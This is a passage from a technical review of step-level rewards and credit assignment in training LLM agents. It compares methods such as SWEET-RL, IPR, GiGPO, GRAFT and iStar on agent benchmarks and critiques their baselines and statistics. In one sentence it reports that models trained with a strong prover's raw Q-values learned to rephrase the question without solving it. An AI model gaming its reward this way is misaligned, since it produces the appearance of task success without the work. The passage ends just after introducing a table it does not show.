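Every policy's advantages lead to the same best policy, but some may get the agent there faster. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue against using the agent's own advantages. Subtracting $V(s)$ from the agent's Q-values doesn't change the average update, so adding the agent's own advantages to the outcome reward only makes that update larger. Accurate advantages could still reduce the noise, though.

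They instead measure progress under a second policy $\mu$, the prover, and weight each step by

$$w_t = Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,\mathrm{Adv}^{\mu}(s_t,a_t)$$

A step that raises the prover's chance of success earns credit even if the agent goes on to fail. A very strong prover succeeds after good and bad steps alike, and a very weak one fails after both, so neither helps distinguish them. Setlur and colleagues suggest using a best-of-$K$ version of the agent, which makes $K$ continuations and keeps the best. If the agent succeeds with probability $Q$ after a step, this prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-Q)^K$. The table shows the difference in the chance of success between taking the mug and searching a cabinet under such provers, for the mug agent and for one that succeeds a tenth as often.

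| $K$ | Mug agent (Q of 0.6 and 0.2) | Weaker agent (Q of 0.06 and 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 32 | 0.001 | 0.39 |

The theorem gives a lower bound on the improvement from one update. The bound rises as the prover's advantages vary more across the agent's actions, and falls as they conflict more with the agent's own. A prover weaker than the agent can therefore help. The proof assumes exact knowledge of both policies' values and a separate probability for every situation.

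This bonus lacks the protection of shaping, because each action gets credit only for its own bonus and not for later ones. If later bonuses counted too, the bonuses would add up to $J(\pi)-J(\mu)$, and the average update would point the same way as with outcomes alone. Ignoring them lets the prover change the direction of the update, for better or worse. Suppose the shopping agent has already learned to go to B and choose carefully. Its own Q-values are 1 for B and 2/3 for C, but the advantages under the careless $\mu$ are 0 and 1/2. With $\alpha=1$, C gets 7/6 and B gets 1, so training pushes the agent away from the better shop.

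In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the method raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters by more than 7 percentage points over outcome rewards, and it was about six times as sample-efficient. When Setlur and colleagues used a strong prover's raw Q-values instead, the models learned to rephrase the question without solving it. These experiments did not include agents.

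### When outcomes are provably worse

The equivalence theorem assumes recorded data, but an agent in online training has to find good attempts itself. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for this case that learns from outcomes alone. For a task with $H$ steps, it needs about $H$ times as many attempts as a comparable algorithm with step rewards, or 50 times as many for a 50-step task. This result requires bounded coverability, meaning that a single dataset could cover every policy under consideration reasonably well.

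Without that condition, the gap can be very large. Chen and colleagues construct a family of two-step problems whose rewards depend on $d$ unknown numbers. With step rewards, about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts are enough to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. With outcome rewards alone, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially in $d$. Because the problems have only two steps, the difficulty comes from the structure of the rewards, not from a long delay.

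They also show that fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can fail completely, because the model's errors may keep the learner from making the attempts that would correct them. Their algorithm avoids this by fitting rewards and values together and estimating the value of promising policies optimistically, neither of which PPO or GRPO does.

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims a smaller gap that would apply to ordinary reasoning chains. The task is to learn a verifier that decides whether a chain of $n$ steps reaches the right answer. According to the thesis, training with labels for final answers alone requires about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples as training with labels for every step, which is about 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 12.8 times as many for 50.

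Guo's claim requires "chain non-redundancy", which means that two models can give the same distribution of final answers but differ in their intermediate steps. Without this condition, the claimed gap disappears. Agents easily meet it, since two agents can succeed equally often by different routes. The claim is also compatible with the equivalence theorem, which allows any polynomial gap and concerns policies rather than verifiers.

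But the printed proof does not establish the ratio. For $T$ examples, the thesis bounds the error with step labels from above by a multiple of $n\ln(T/n)/T$, and the error with final labels from below by the same multiple of $n\ln T/T$. With 20 steps and 10,000 examples, these bounds differ by a factor of 1.5, whereas the formula gives 6.7. Guo reports a measured ratio of 4.8 on mathematics problems averaging 14.3 steps, where the formula predicts 5.4 before a correction for label noise. The formula is therefore best treated as a conjecture with some support from experiments on mathematics problems. The exponential gap found by Chen and colleagues is better established, and the coverability assumption reconciles it with near-equivalence.

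### Predictions for experiments

If a PRM learns only from the outcomes of the agent's attempts, theory suggests that improvement can come from less noise in each update, better exploration, or an algorithm that makes better use of the same results. The benefit of less noise should shrink as attempts accumulate. With unlimited attempts, even RFT moves each step's probability in the direction of that step's advantage. A fair test would compare the methods at several data sizes, because an experiment at one size cannot show whether the benefit shrinks.

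Better exploration should matter most when success is rare. If an agent succeeds in 1% of attempts, a group of eight contains no success 92% of the time, and GRPO then learns nothing from outcomes. A PRM can still rank the failed attempts if it has learned useful information from other tasks or sources. If a PRM still performs better when successes are plentiful, the likely explanation is that it has extra information or that the outcome-based baseline is poorly tuned.

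These predictions are rough, because real agents break the assumptions behind the theorems. The true reward model may not be among the candidates, and training rarely finds the best policy for the rewards it is given. Poor coverage is probably the most serious problem. If a recorded ColBench agent never asked about missing details, the coverage number for a policy that does ask is infinite. The developer can't learn the value of asking from those recordings, even with true step rewards in addition to total rewards, and needs new attempts or a PRM with outside knowledge.

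## Training experiments on recorded attempts

A direct way to compare learning rules is to apply each one to the same batch of recorded attempts. Zhou and colleagues did this with ColBench, in the cleanest comparison of RFT, whole-attempt DPO and step-level scores on an agent task.

### Three learning rules on the same attempts

Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B made 15,000 attempts at the programming tasks while a 70-billion-parameter model simulated the human. Zhou and colleagues used these attempts to train the 8B model with RFT, with multi-turn DPO and with SWEET-RL, which applies DPO to single responses ranked by its critic. They also trained a 70B agent on the 8B model's attempts, and an 8B agent on 6,000 attempts at web design.

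| Training | Programming, 8B | Programming, 70B | Web design, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 35.0 | 33.8 |
| RFT | 28.2 | 31.9 | 38.6 |
| Multi-turn DPO | 34.4 | 41.8 | 42.8 |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4 | 45.6 | 48.2 |

The programming columns give the percentage of tasks solved. The design column gives the percentage of tasks on which the agent's page came closer to the target than the page made by GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chat model at the time.

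For the 8B programming agent, multi-turn DPO scored about six points higher than RFT, and SWEET-RL scored about six points higher than multi-turn DPO. SWEET-RL's score of 40.4% equals GPT-4o's on these tasks. With 1,000 test tasks, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a six-point gap is unlikely to come from the choice of tasks. The design result is less certain because it rests on only 500 tasks. Zhou and colleagues report one figure per method, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

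RFT trained the 70B agent to imitate a weaker model's attempts word for word, and the agent got worse. Multi-turn DPO used the same text but trained the agent on the difference between good and bad attempts, and the agent improved by almost seven points.

SWEET-RL avoids most of the problem because it takes only the situations from the recordings. The current agent writes 16 responses to each situation, and the critic ranks them. The preferred response is picked at random from the top half and the rejected one from the bottom half. The 70B agent therefore trained on its own responses. Some of SWEET-RL's lead over multi-turn DPO may come from these fresh responses rather than from the critic's ability to assign credit.

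The critic also had the reference solution, which the other methods lacked. Without it, SWEET-RL scored 31.2%, below multi-turn DPO's 34.4%. The difference is about one and a half standard errors, which is weak evidence that the step scores did harm and no evidence that they helped. When the critic had the reference solution but used a new output layer, the agent solved slightly more tasks than with multi-turn DPO but passed fewer individual unit tests (45.3% against 48.0%).

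These results fit the theoretical point that a PRM trained only on outcomes contains no new information about the task. The effect of data size also suggests that the critic did more than reduce noise. Multi-turn DPO performed better with 3,000 training samples, and SWEET-RL overtook it only with more. If the critic had mainly reduced noise, it should have helped most when attempts were scarce, but it first needed enough attempts to become reliable. A developer with only a few thousand recordings would probably do better with whole-attempt DPO.

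Zhou and colleagues left out PPO because it requires new attempts, which are expensive to collect when the agent works with people. But in ColBench a language model plays the human, so they could have run PPO and measured how much worse an agent performs when it learns only from recorded attempts.

### Three rounds of online DPO on ALFWorld

Choudhury alternated between collecting attempts and training on them. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, served as both the agent and the PRM. After imitation training, the agent solved 64.9% of the ALFWorld games in new rooms. Three rounds of online DPO with AgentPRM (Cornell) raised this to 73.9%, then 85.8%, then 88.1%, and the average number of actions fell from 14.9 to 12.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger general model, solved 76.1% with the same prompt and no training.

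The paper gives the test set size as both 134 and 136 games, but the percentages fit 134. The first round therefore added 12 solved games, the second added 16, and the third added three. Most of the improvement came after 150 training steps in the first round and before 150 steps in the second. Choudhury suggests that the second PRM was a better guide because it had learned from more successful attempts.

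These are large gains, but the study does not show how much of them came from the PRM, because it has no RFT, PPO or outcome-only online DPO baseline. RFT on the successful attempts from the same data might have produced much of the improvement with less compute. The starting agent and the large prompted models are weak comparisons because none of them had been trained on their own attempts at the task.

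The number of practice attempts is also unclear. The description of the main experiment gives 10,000 per round, but a later comparison by Choudhury attributes the same results (73.9% and 85.8%) to 70,000. The larger number may be right, because in a separate experiment with 10,000 attempts the success rate fell from 64% to 32% before it recovered, and the main run had no such drop.

### Demonstrations, better practice and reward shaping

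Choudhury's InversePRM did about as well using expert demonstrations instead of a success check. Its agent solved 82.8% of tasks after one round and 86.6% after two, close to the expert's 91.0%. An agent trained with SFT on the same demonstrations solved 63.4%.

The paper's explanation is that an imitator cannot recover after it strays from the expert's path, because the demonstrations contain no such situations. InversePRM collects the agent's own attempts and so trains it in the situations it ends up in. SFT had only the demonstrations, while InversePRM also had 10,000 attempts by the agent, so the comparison is not between two ways of using the same data.

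The expert demonstrations mainly saved InversePRM time. It was 12 games ahead of AgentPRM after the first round and one game ahead after the second. An expert can show the agent successful methods that would otherwise take it many attempts to find, but an agent that keeps practising may find them anyway.

Two further experiments kept the first-round PRM and the starting agent fixed, and changed only what the agent practised on. In the first, half of the situations came from the expert's attempts instead of the agent's own. The success rate peaked at 82%, compared with 73.9% in the ordinary first round. In the second, while the agent was writing its candidate responses, Choudhury added a few lines of instructions to the prompt to form a strategy first, such as a hypothesis about where the object might be, and to explore different strategies. He then removed these instructions and trained the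 agent on the original prompt. The success rate peaked at 84%.

The same PRM could produce an agent that solved 74% of games or 84%. A PRM can only rank the responses it receives, so if both responses search a cabinet, the higher-ranked one is still a cabinet search. The added instructions made the candidates more varied, and the expert's situations let the agent practise parts of the task that it rarely reached alone. Both figures are somewhat inflated because they are the highest points of single training curves, but the gains are as large as the one that ordinary online DPO achieved in the first round.

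The run that collapsed to 32% was the one without shaping in the reward-shaping experiment. When Choudhury mixed the reference policy's advantage into the targets, success rose steadily for 700 training steps and reached 82%. The reference policy solved 65% of the games, so the agent did more than copy it. But the shaped run also used the reference policy's 70,000 attempts, so the experiment does not show that shaping works better than ordinary targets computed from an equally large dataset.

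### The first comparisons, in 2024

Song and colleagues' version of multi-turn DPO, called exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), became the standard whole-attempt baseline. Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, added step-level comparisons to it. Their method, IPR, works as follows:

1. The agent follows an expert attempt up to some step and then proposes its own action.
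2. A frozen copy of the imitation-trained agent makes five continuations after the expert's action and five after the agent's. The average final reward is the score of each action.
3. If the agent's action scores lower by more than a set margin, and its attempt also ends with a lower reward, the rest of the expert's attempt and the rest of the agent's become a training pair.
4. The agent trains on a sum of three losses: DPO on whole attempts, DPO on these partial attempts, and imitation of the better attempts.

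Xiong and colleagues tested it with Llama-2-7B on WebShop, ALFWorld and InterCodeSQL. In InterCodeSQL, an agent answers questions by querying a database. The table gives the average reward times 100, which on ALFWorld is the success rate in percent.

| Method | WebShop | InterCodeSQL | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60.2 | 54.9 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| PPO on outcomes | 64.2 | 52.4 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
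| RFT | 63.6 | 56.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 57.2 | 68.6 | 72.4 |
| PPO on step rewards | 64.0 | 60.2 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| IPR | 71.3 | 61.3 | 70.3 | 74.7 |

RFT barely improved on SFT, and ETO beat both on every task. The two PPO rows use the same kind of update with different rewards, but comparing them is not a reliable test of step rewards. Almost all of the difference between them comes from ALFWorld, where training on outcomes left the agent far worse than before, probably because the training was unstable. On WebShop, step rewards made no difference to PPO.

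IPR beat ETO by 3.0 points on average. Removing only the step-level pairs from IPR tests their effect more directly, because whole-attempt DPO and the imitation loss stay in place. This lowered the score by 4.9 points on WebShop, 3.3 on InterCodeSQL and 4.5 on ALFWorld in new rooms. Removing the imitation loss lowered scores far more, taking InterCodeSQL from 61.3 to 31.7. DPO only widens the gap between the probabilities of two responses, so it can make both less likely. The imitation loss prevents this, which matters when few actions are correct.

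There are reasons to discount IPR's lead. Xiong and colleagues report the best round of training for both IPR and ETO. IPR's WebShop score was 68.2 after three rounds, 71.3 after four and 68.1 after five, and the third- and fifth-round scores were less than a point above ETO's best. With only 200 test tasks, some of the fourth-round peak is likely to be luck. IPR also took 5.3 hours to train on WebShop, compared with 2.5 for ETO.

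In most of these experiments, IPR computed each step's score from new continuations instead of using a PRM. Xiong and colleagues also tried replacing the continuations with a PRM trained on 70,000 WebShop actions by two Llama-2 models. They used this PRM to build the training pairs.

| Agent | ETO's score | Points IPR adds with PRM scores | Points IPR adds with continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 67.4 | +1.5 | +3.9 |
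| Llama-2-13B | 68.9 | +1.8 | +3.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.2 | +4.4 | +5.8 |

The PRM kept between two-fifths and three-quarters of the improvement. It worked best for Llama-3-8B, although none of its training data came from that model. This helps developers who want to train several agents on one task, because they have to run the compute-intensive continuations only once. The results also show how much of the improvement can be lost by using a PRM instead of the estimates it learns from.

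*From Novice to Expert* (Deng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) introduces StepAgent, which uses neither continuations nor a PRM. The agent proposes an action in each situation from an expert attempt, and DPO trains it to prefer the expert's action to its own. This needs no reward or further interaction with the environment. Its weakness is that it treats the expert's action as always better, so if the agent finds an equally good action, or phrases the same action differently, the loss still pushes it away from its own choice. A second version of StepAgent infers a reward for each step by comparing the expert's behavior with the agent's, much as InversePRM does.

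### Smaller comparisons on newer models

In *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) reran ETO and IPR on newer models and found almost no difference between them. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on the same three environments, with three runs per method. The scores below are averages over the environments and include both rewards and success rates.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
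|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.0 | 60.9 |
| RFT | 53.8 | 62.2 |
| ETO | 55.4 | 63.5 |
| IPR | 55.5 | 63.8 |

The differences between ETO and IPR are smaller than the variation between runs. Gao and colleagues had little incentive to tune the baselines because they were promoting their own method, but they had no obvious reason to favour ETO over IPR. Their rerun therefore casts serious doubt on the earlier result. RFT again improved only slightly on SFT, and whole-attempt DPO again did better than both.

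One possible explanation is noise in the step scores. If an agent has a 50% chance of success after a certain action, the success rate in five continuations has a standard error of 22 percentage points. Many pairs will be in the wrong order or reach the margin by luck. Gao and colleagues propose comparing short groups of actions, such as going to the fridge, opening it and taking out an apple. Choosing a group is likely to affect the outcome more than choosing one action, so the same number of continuations gives a clearer comparison.

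The method combines pairs of whole attempts, single steps and groups of steps, and introduces the easier group pairs first. With groups of three consecutive actions, it scored 56.7 on the smaller model and 66.3 on the larger. When GPT-4o divided the attempts into meaningful subtasks instead, the scores rose to 59.4 and 67.3. Removing the group pairs reduced performance more than removing either of the other kinds. This suggests that single steps may be too small a unit, although the method also had more training pairs than ETO or IPR and used a stronger model to prepare some of them.

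A small pilot on software repairs found no such benefit. In *Trajectories That Segment Themselves* (2026), the agent marks where each phase of its work ends, and DPO then compares phases. After this training, the agent solved 14 of 20 tasks, the same number as the SFT model it started from. Each model solved two tasks that the other did not. Twenty tasks are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

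*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) revisits the idea behind StepAgent and addresses its main weakness. At each step of an expert attempt, the current agent proposes four actions. The program discards any equivalent to the expert's action and uses the most probable of the rest as the rejected action. Training combines DPO with an imitation loss. It also shows the model the same decisions in several formats, so that it learns which action to take, not just how to write it.

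A comparison of Agentic-DPO with ETO used the same expert data for both, with Qwen3.5 models and three runs per method. On $\tau$-bench retail, where an agent handles requests from a shop's simulated customers, the 2B agent solved 18.0% of tasks after SFT, 28.5% after ETO and 35.2% after Agentic-DPO. The 9B agent solved 21.7%, 20.9% and 41.4%, respectively. ETO's 20.9% is an average over runs with a standard deviation of 11.8 points, so a single run, which is all that most of the older studies report, could have made ETO look either useless or fairly good.

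The variety of formats accounts for part of the improvement. Chen and Yuille tested this with the 2B model on StableToolBench, a benchmark for using software tools. Without the extra formats, Agentic-DPO, which compares single steps, did slightly better than ETO on the ordinary tasks (88.0% against 85.3%) but worse on versions with changes such as renamed tools (76.6% against 81.3%). Agentic-DPO is also evidence about step-level training without a PRM, since it relies on the expert to identify the better action.

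### Changing only the source of the score

*PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) used step-level pairs throughout and tested whether a PRM improved them. Its agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia, often several times. The agent can guess the right answer even after a search returns a misleading page, so a method that scores only answers would reward the bad search. To catch such cases, a 32B model that was given the correct answer labelled about 110,000 steps as good or bad. An 8B PRM then learned to explain what was right or wrong with a step and label it good or bad.

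For each training question, the program grows a tree of possible searches and answers. It ranks the alternatives at each point by

$$V(s)=\bar Q(s)+\alpha\,\hat r(s)$$

where $\bar Q(s)$ summarises the scores that the search has passed back from later steps, $\hat r(s)$ is the PRM's verdict of 0 or 1, and $\alpha$ sets the verdict's weight. A DPO update then trains Qwen2.5-7B on pairs of better and worse steps. In the comparison without a PRM, the program builds the pairs in the same way but ranks them only by how well the final answers match the correct ones.

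The agent gave exactly the right answer to 34.5% of questions with the PRM and 32.7% without it, averaged over five test sets. This gain of 1.8 points is less secure than it looks. It was the best of three settings for $\alpha$:

| Weight of the PRM's verdict | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| 0 (no PRM) | 32.7% |
| 0.3 | 34.5% |
| 0.5 | 31.4% |
| 1.0 | 33.4% |

A real effect should not disappear at 0.5 and return at 1.0, so the differences probably include a lot of variation between training runs. The three settings with a PRM average 33.1%, only 0.4 points above the one without. One of the five test sets has just 125 questions but counts for a fifth of the average.

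Other choices mattered at least as much as the PRM. Using two branches at each point in the search tree instead of three lowered the score to 32.6%, about the same loss as removing the PRM. Kim and colleagues also compared learning rules on the same PRM-ranked steps. Imitating the preferred steps gave 30.2%, and KTO, which learns from individual good and bad examples instead of pairs, gave 28.0%. DPO beat imitation by 4.3 points, more than twice the apparent benefit of the PRM. RFT also did worse than multi-turn DPO on every task in ColBench.

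Kim and colleagues had the agent rewrite steps in response to criticism in the PRM's written explanations, then added the results to the training pairs. This lowered exact answers by 10.7 points. The rewritten steps no longer resembled what the agent would write when searching by itself, and a filter based on final answers could not detect the change in style.

### Extra information, extra samples and different starting models

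Experiments on recorded attempts can show which training rule makes better use of a given dataset. They also take fairly little compute to repeat, because the environment does not have to run during every update. But they can isolate the effect of step scores only if the methods have the same information and a similar number of samples, and in most of these studies the methods differ in at least one of the two.

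In ColBench, a fair baseline for SWEET-RL would also use the reference solutions. For example, the judge that scores whole attempts could read the reference code and give partial credit to failed programs that were nearly right. Multi-turn DPO would then have more pairs to learn from, still without step scores. If SWEET-RL still performed better, that would be stronger evidence that assigning credit to individual steps helps.

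The methods can differ greatly in how many samples they generate. For a ten-step expert attempt, IPR generates up to about 100 continuations, while ETO generates one new attempt. SWEET-RL needs no extra interaction with the environment, but the agent generates 16 responses in every situation. If the 15,000 programming attempts averaged five steps, that would be 1.2 million responses, compared with none for multi-turn DPO on stored attempts. To separate the effect of credit assignment from that of extra practice, a developer could give the whole-attempt method the same amount of compute for generating new attempts.

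Comparisons between papers are even less reliable, because the starting models differ. On ALFWorld's new rooms, Choudhury's 3B agent rose from 64.9% to 88.1%, while Xiong and colleagues' 7B agent rose from 67.2% to 74.7%. The first gain is about three times as large, but the agents came from different generations of Llama, learned from different demonstrations and had very different amounts of practice. Gao and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B reached 73.6% with SFT alone, close to the 74.7% that Xiong and colleagues' Llama-2-7B reached only with IPR.

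The two closest tests of a PRM that learns only from outcomes gave opposite results. Zhou and colleagues' critic without the reference solution scored 3.2 points lower than whole-attempt DPO. Xiong and colleagues' PRM scored between 1.5 and 4.4 points higher than ETO, but it was trained on several additional continuations for each of 70,000 actions, and the agent's training included an imitation loss. Neither study compares such a PRM with outcome-only online DPO at an equal number of attempts.

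## Experiments in online reinforcement learning

In online reinforcement learning, the agent makes fresh attempts with its latest policy before every update. The usual baseline is PPO or GRPO trained on the final result alone. How much step scores appear to help depends on how well the researchers ran that baseline. PPO's published success rates on ALFWorld, for example, range from 22% to 80%.

### PPO's results on ALFWorld

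The low figure comes from Song and colleagues, who in 2024 used PPO as a baseline for ETO, their whole-attempt DPO method. Their PPO agent solved 22.1% of the games in familiar rooms and 29.1% in new ones. Later tables repeat both numbers, including the one in which Xiong and colleagues report that their step-level method, IPR, beats PPO by more than 45 points.

The high figure comes from *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025). The table shows each agent's success rate before and after PPO.

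| Study and model | Before PPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat, familiar rooms | 60.0 | 22.1 |
| Song and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat, new rooms | 67.2 | 29.1 |
| Feng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 4.1 | 54.4 |
| Feng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.8 | 80.4 |

Song and colleagues trained an agent on expert attempts and then with PPO, which lowered its score by 38 points, more than half of its starting score. They blame the instability of reinforcement learning, especially with pass-or-fail rewards. On WebShop, where rewards are graded, PPO raised the average score slightly, from 63.1 to 64.2. The 38-point drop makes that run a poor baseline, whether the method or the tuning caused it. Readers cannot tell which, because the paper gives no learning rate, number of attempts or other PPO settings.

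Feng and colleagues gave their agents no expert attempts to learn from. Each training run had 150 updates with 128 attempts per update, or 19,200 attempts in total, and the results are averages over three runs. All the reinforcement learning methods used the same settings, so PPO received no special tuning.

Feng and colleagues' task was also easier in one respect, because their prompt lists every action the game will accept at that moment. Song and colleagues' prompt lists nine types of command, and the agent has to work out which objects they apply to. The base models differ by more than a year of progress. Neither study varies these factors one at a time, so the cause of the improvement is unclear.

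Other runs support the 7B figure. *TrajEvolve* (2026) reports 79.7% for PPO with the same model, and *BLPO* (2026) reprints figures of 77.1% and 76.2% from another study. The 1.5B figure is less certain, since *TrajEvolve* reports 64.8%, ten points above Feng and colleagues' result. Many other tables copy the 2025 numbers, including ones in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) and Du, Liu and colleagues' *Depth Before Breadth* (2026), so the frequent appearance of 80.4% in 2026 adds little evidence.

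The older experiments therefore give little support to the claim that step-level methods beat PPO on ALFWorld. Step-level credit still does better than PPO in the newer experiments, but with the 7B model its lead is about ten points instead of 45.

### Comparing actions from the same situation

Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO, extends GRPO to assign credit to individual steps without a reward model. Agents often return to the same web page or room, within one attempt or across attempts at the same task. Once the attempts have finished, GiGPO finds these repeated situations and compares what happened after each action taken there.

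The weight of a step has two parts:

$$A(a_t) = A^E(\tau) + \omega\,A^S(a_t), \qquad A^S(a_t) = \frac{R_t - \text{mean}(R)}{F}$$

$A^E$ is the advantage of the whole attempt, as in GRPO, and $\omega$ is 1 in the experiments. $R_t$ is the attempt's reward from step $t$ onwards, discounted by 0.95 per step. The mean covers every action taken from the same situation. $F$ is either the standard deviation of those rewards or 1.

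In a WebShop example adapted from the paper, an agent on a results page opens the wrong product, goes back, opens the right one and buys it. In another attempt, the agent clicks "next page" and eventually fails. With a final reward of 1, opening the right product has a discounted reward of 0.95, opening the wrong one has 0.86, and "next page" has 0. Their average is 0.60, so the step advantages are +0.35, +0.26 and −0.60 when $F$ is 1. GiGPO ranks the three actions correctly, but opening the wrong product still gets positive credit because the agent went on to buy the right one.

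AgentPRM (Cornell) also averages results over shared situations, but it requires the entire history to match. GiGPO requires only the environment's current state to match, which happens far more often. On ALFWorld, more than 65% of the distinct states in a group of attempts occurred more than once. However, the looser match can group agents whose chances of success differ. For example, an agent that has already searched every drawer may be in the same state as one that has searched none.

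| Training | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4 | 80.4 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.1 | 90.2 | 67.4 | 75.2 |

These are success rates in percent, and the GiGPO row uses $F=1$. Every method had the same number of attempts. GiGPO's extra calculations took 0.54 seconds of an iteration of about 363 seconds, or 0.15%. (The paper gives "< 0.002%", probably because a percent sign was added to a fraction.) GiGPO's lead over GRPO is nearly the same at both model sizes. GRPO is far ahead of PPO with the small model, but PPO is slightly ahead with the larger one, by less than the variation between runs.

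Other groups have rerun GiGPO with mixed results. Fan and colleagues found an even larger lead over GRPO on ALFWorld with the 1.5B model, 86.3% against 66.3%. Liu and colleagues, who developed iStar, found a lead of only four points on WebShop with the 7B model and almost none on a visual version of Sokoban, 85.9% against 85.6%. In open-ended conversation, states rarely repeat, so GiGPO is nearly the same as ordinary GRPO.

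### Joining attempts into a graph

GiGPO still scores an action by how its own attempt ended. In the mug attempt where the agent took the mug, washed it and then failed, the step advantages without discounting or scaling are −0.4, −0.6 and −0.75, so both good steps are penalized.

GRAFT, introduced by Yao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Definition*, corrects this by joining all the attempts at a task into one graph. Each state is a point in the graph, and each action is an arrow to the next state. The final states have a value of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The program then works backwards, setting the value of every other state to the average value of the states that followed it, slightly discounted. The basic step advantage is the change in value:

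$$A_t = \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

With no discount, the three mug steps get weights of +0.2, +0.15 and −0.75, the same as a perfect value model would give in PPO. The good steps get credit because other attempts passed through the same states and succeeded. The paper proves that this estimate has no more error than GiGPO's or GRPO's if the environment is deterministic and the state values are exact, but with only eight attempts per task, the values are rough estimates.

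GRAFT solved 97.4% of the ALFWorld games and 82.3% of the WebShop tasks with the 1.5B model, and 98.4% and 82.8% with the 7B model. These results are averages over three runs, and GRAFT used the same number of attempts as GiGPO. The graph calculations took 0.43% of the training time. The GRAFT results are new, but the paper copies the baseline results from earlier papers.

With the 1.5B model, GRAFT beats GraphGPO, an earlier graph method, by 4.7 points on ALFWorld and 3.6 on WebShop. When Fan and colleagues ran GraphGPO from its released code, it scored 4.1 and 4.9 points below its published results. Two laboratories' runs of the same method can therefore differ by as much as GRAFT's lead.

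GRAFT rescales the advantages within each state. In an ablation on a simpler version of the method, removing this step cut success on ALFWorld from 96.1% to 71.3%, slightly below the published GRPO result. The rescaled numbers no longer fit the definition of advantage, although the paper presents GRAFT as faithful to it. For example, if a state has only one recorded action, rescaling turns any positive advantage into 1, however small it was. The ablation suggests that the size of the step credits matters as much as the accuracy of the values used to compute them.

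GRAFT's benefit is also small on questions that require web searches, where different attempts seldom reach identical text. Averaging its scores on the seven test sets gives 43.6% with a 3B model, against 42.1% for GiGPO. With the 7B model, the figures are 47.6% and 47.2%. (The paper prints higher averages for GRAFT, 45.2% and 48.6%, which do not match the plain mean of its own scores.)

### Rules and learned rewards

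Methods that use graphs or state groups rearrange the information in the outcomes, while other methods score each step directly. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, points out that developers can rarely check an agent's intermediate steps.

Intermediate steps can sometimes be checked directly when the task is simple. Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested their method, MT-GRPO, on questions that the agent answers in two turns, a Wikipedia search followed by an answer. The search turn earns its own reward for a working search and for results that contain the correct answer. Training weights the search turn by both this reward and the outcome, and the answer turn by the outcome alone. The trained 7B agent used the search tool successfully every time and gave exactly the right answer to 50% of the questions. The baselines did so for 20% to 30% of the questions and failed to use the tool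 reliably.

Much of that gain probably came from learning to search at all. The rule also checks the search results against the known answer, which gives the agent more information than a score for its final reply would. The experiment is a useful demonstration, but it has only two turns, so it is weak evidence about tasks with 20 or 50 steps.

iStar learns its step scores from the agent's attempts, using a second language model that it updates alongside the agent. It standardises the scores across a group of attempts and adds them to the outcome advantage. Liu and colleagues tested it mainly with RLOO, a close relative of GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group. The table shows success rates averaged over three runs with 7B models.

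| Training | WebShop | Visual Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 78.2 | not run |
| GRPO | 80.1 | 85.6 |
| RLOO | 77.4 | 86.3 |
| GiGPO | 84.1 | 85.9 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 | 91.7 |

iStar's advantage over plain RLOO is clear on WebShop, but its lead over GiGPO is only 2.4 points, and GiGPO's results varied by 3.9 points between runs. Sokoban provides better evidence. A box pushed into a corner cannot come out again, so one bad step can decide the whole puzzle, and state grouping did not help there. All these figures are the best validation scores from each run, which favours methods whose results fluctuate.

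The methods used the same training configuration and eight attempts per task. iStar generally did better for the same number of GPU-hours, even counting those spent training its second model. On WebShop, it reached plain RLOO's score in about half as many updates.

The results also depended on how the step scores entered the update. In single runs on WebShop, RLOO alone solved 76.6% of the tasks. Adding the step scores to the outcome reward before computing the advantage raised this to 81.3%, while computing a separate advantage for each and adding the two gave 89.1%. A developer who tries only the combined reward could therefore underestimate a PRM.

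Liu and colleagues found smaller gains in SOTOPIA, the social simulation. In the harder scenarios, the Llama-3.1-8B agent scored 8.06 with iStar and 7.92 with GRPO when it talked to itself, and 7.16 and 6.68 when it talked to GPT-4o. The paper reports these gains as 14% and 48%, but they are 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale, or about 2% and 7%.

SOTOPIA also provides a rare direct comparison of DPO with online reinforcement learning. Plain GRPO did substantially better than multi-turn DPO, even when DPO trained on fresh attempts. A language model graded the conversations, so the result may not carry over to tasks with a reliable success check.

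### Judging steps with an outside model

DM-PRM takes its step scores from a decision model that answers one yes-or-no question about each step. Fan and colleagues added these scores to three training methods, all with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The table shows success rates without and with the scores.

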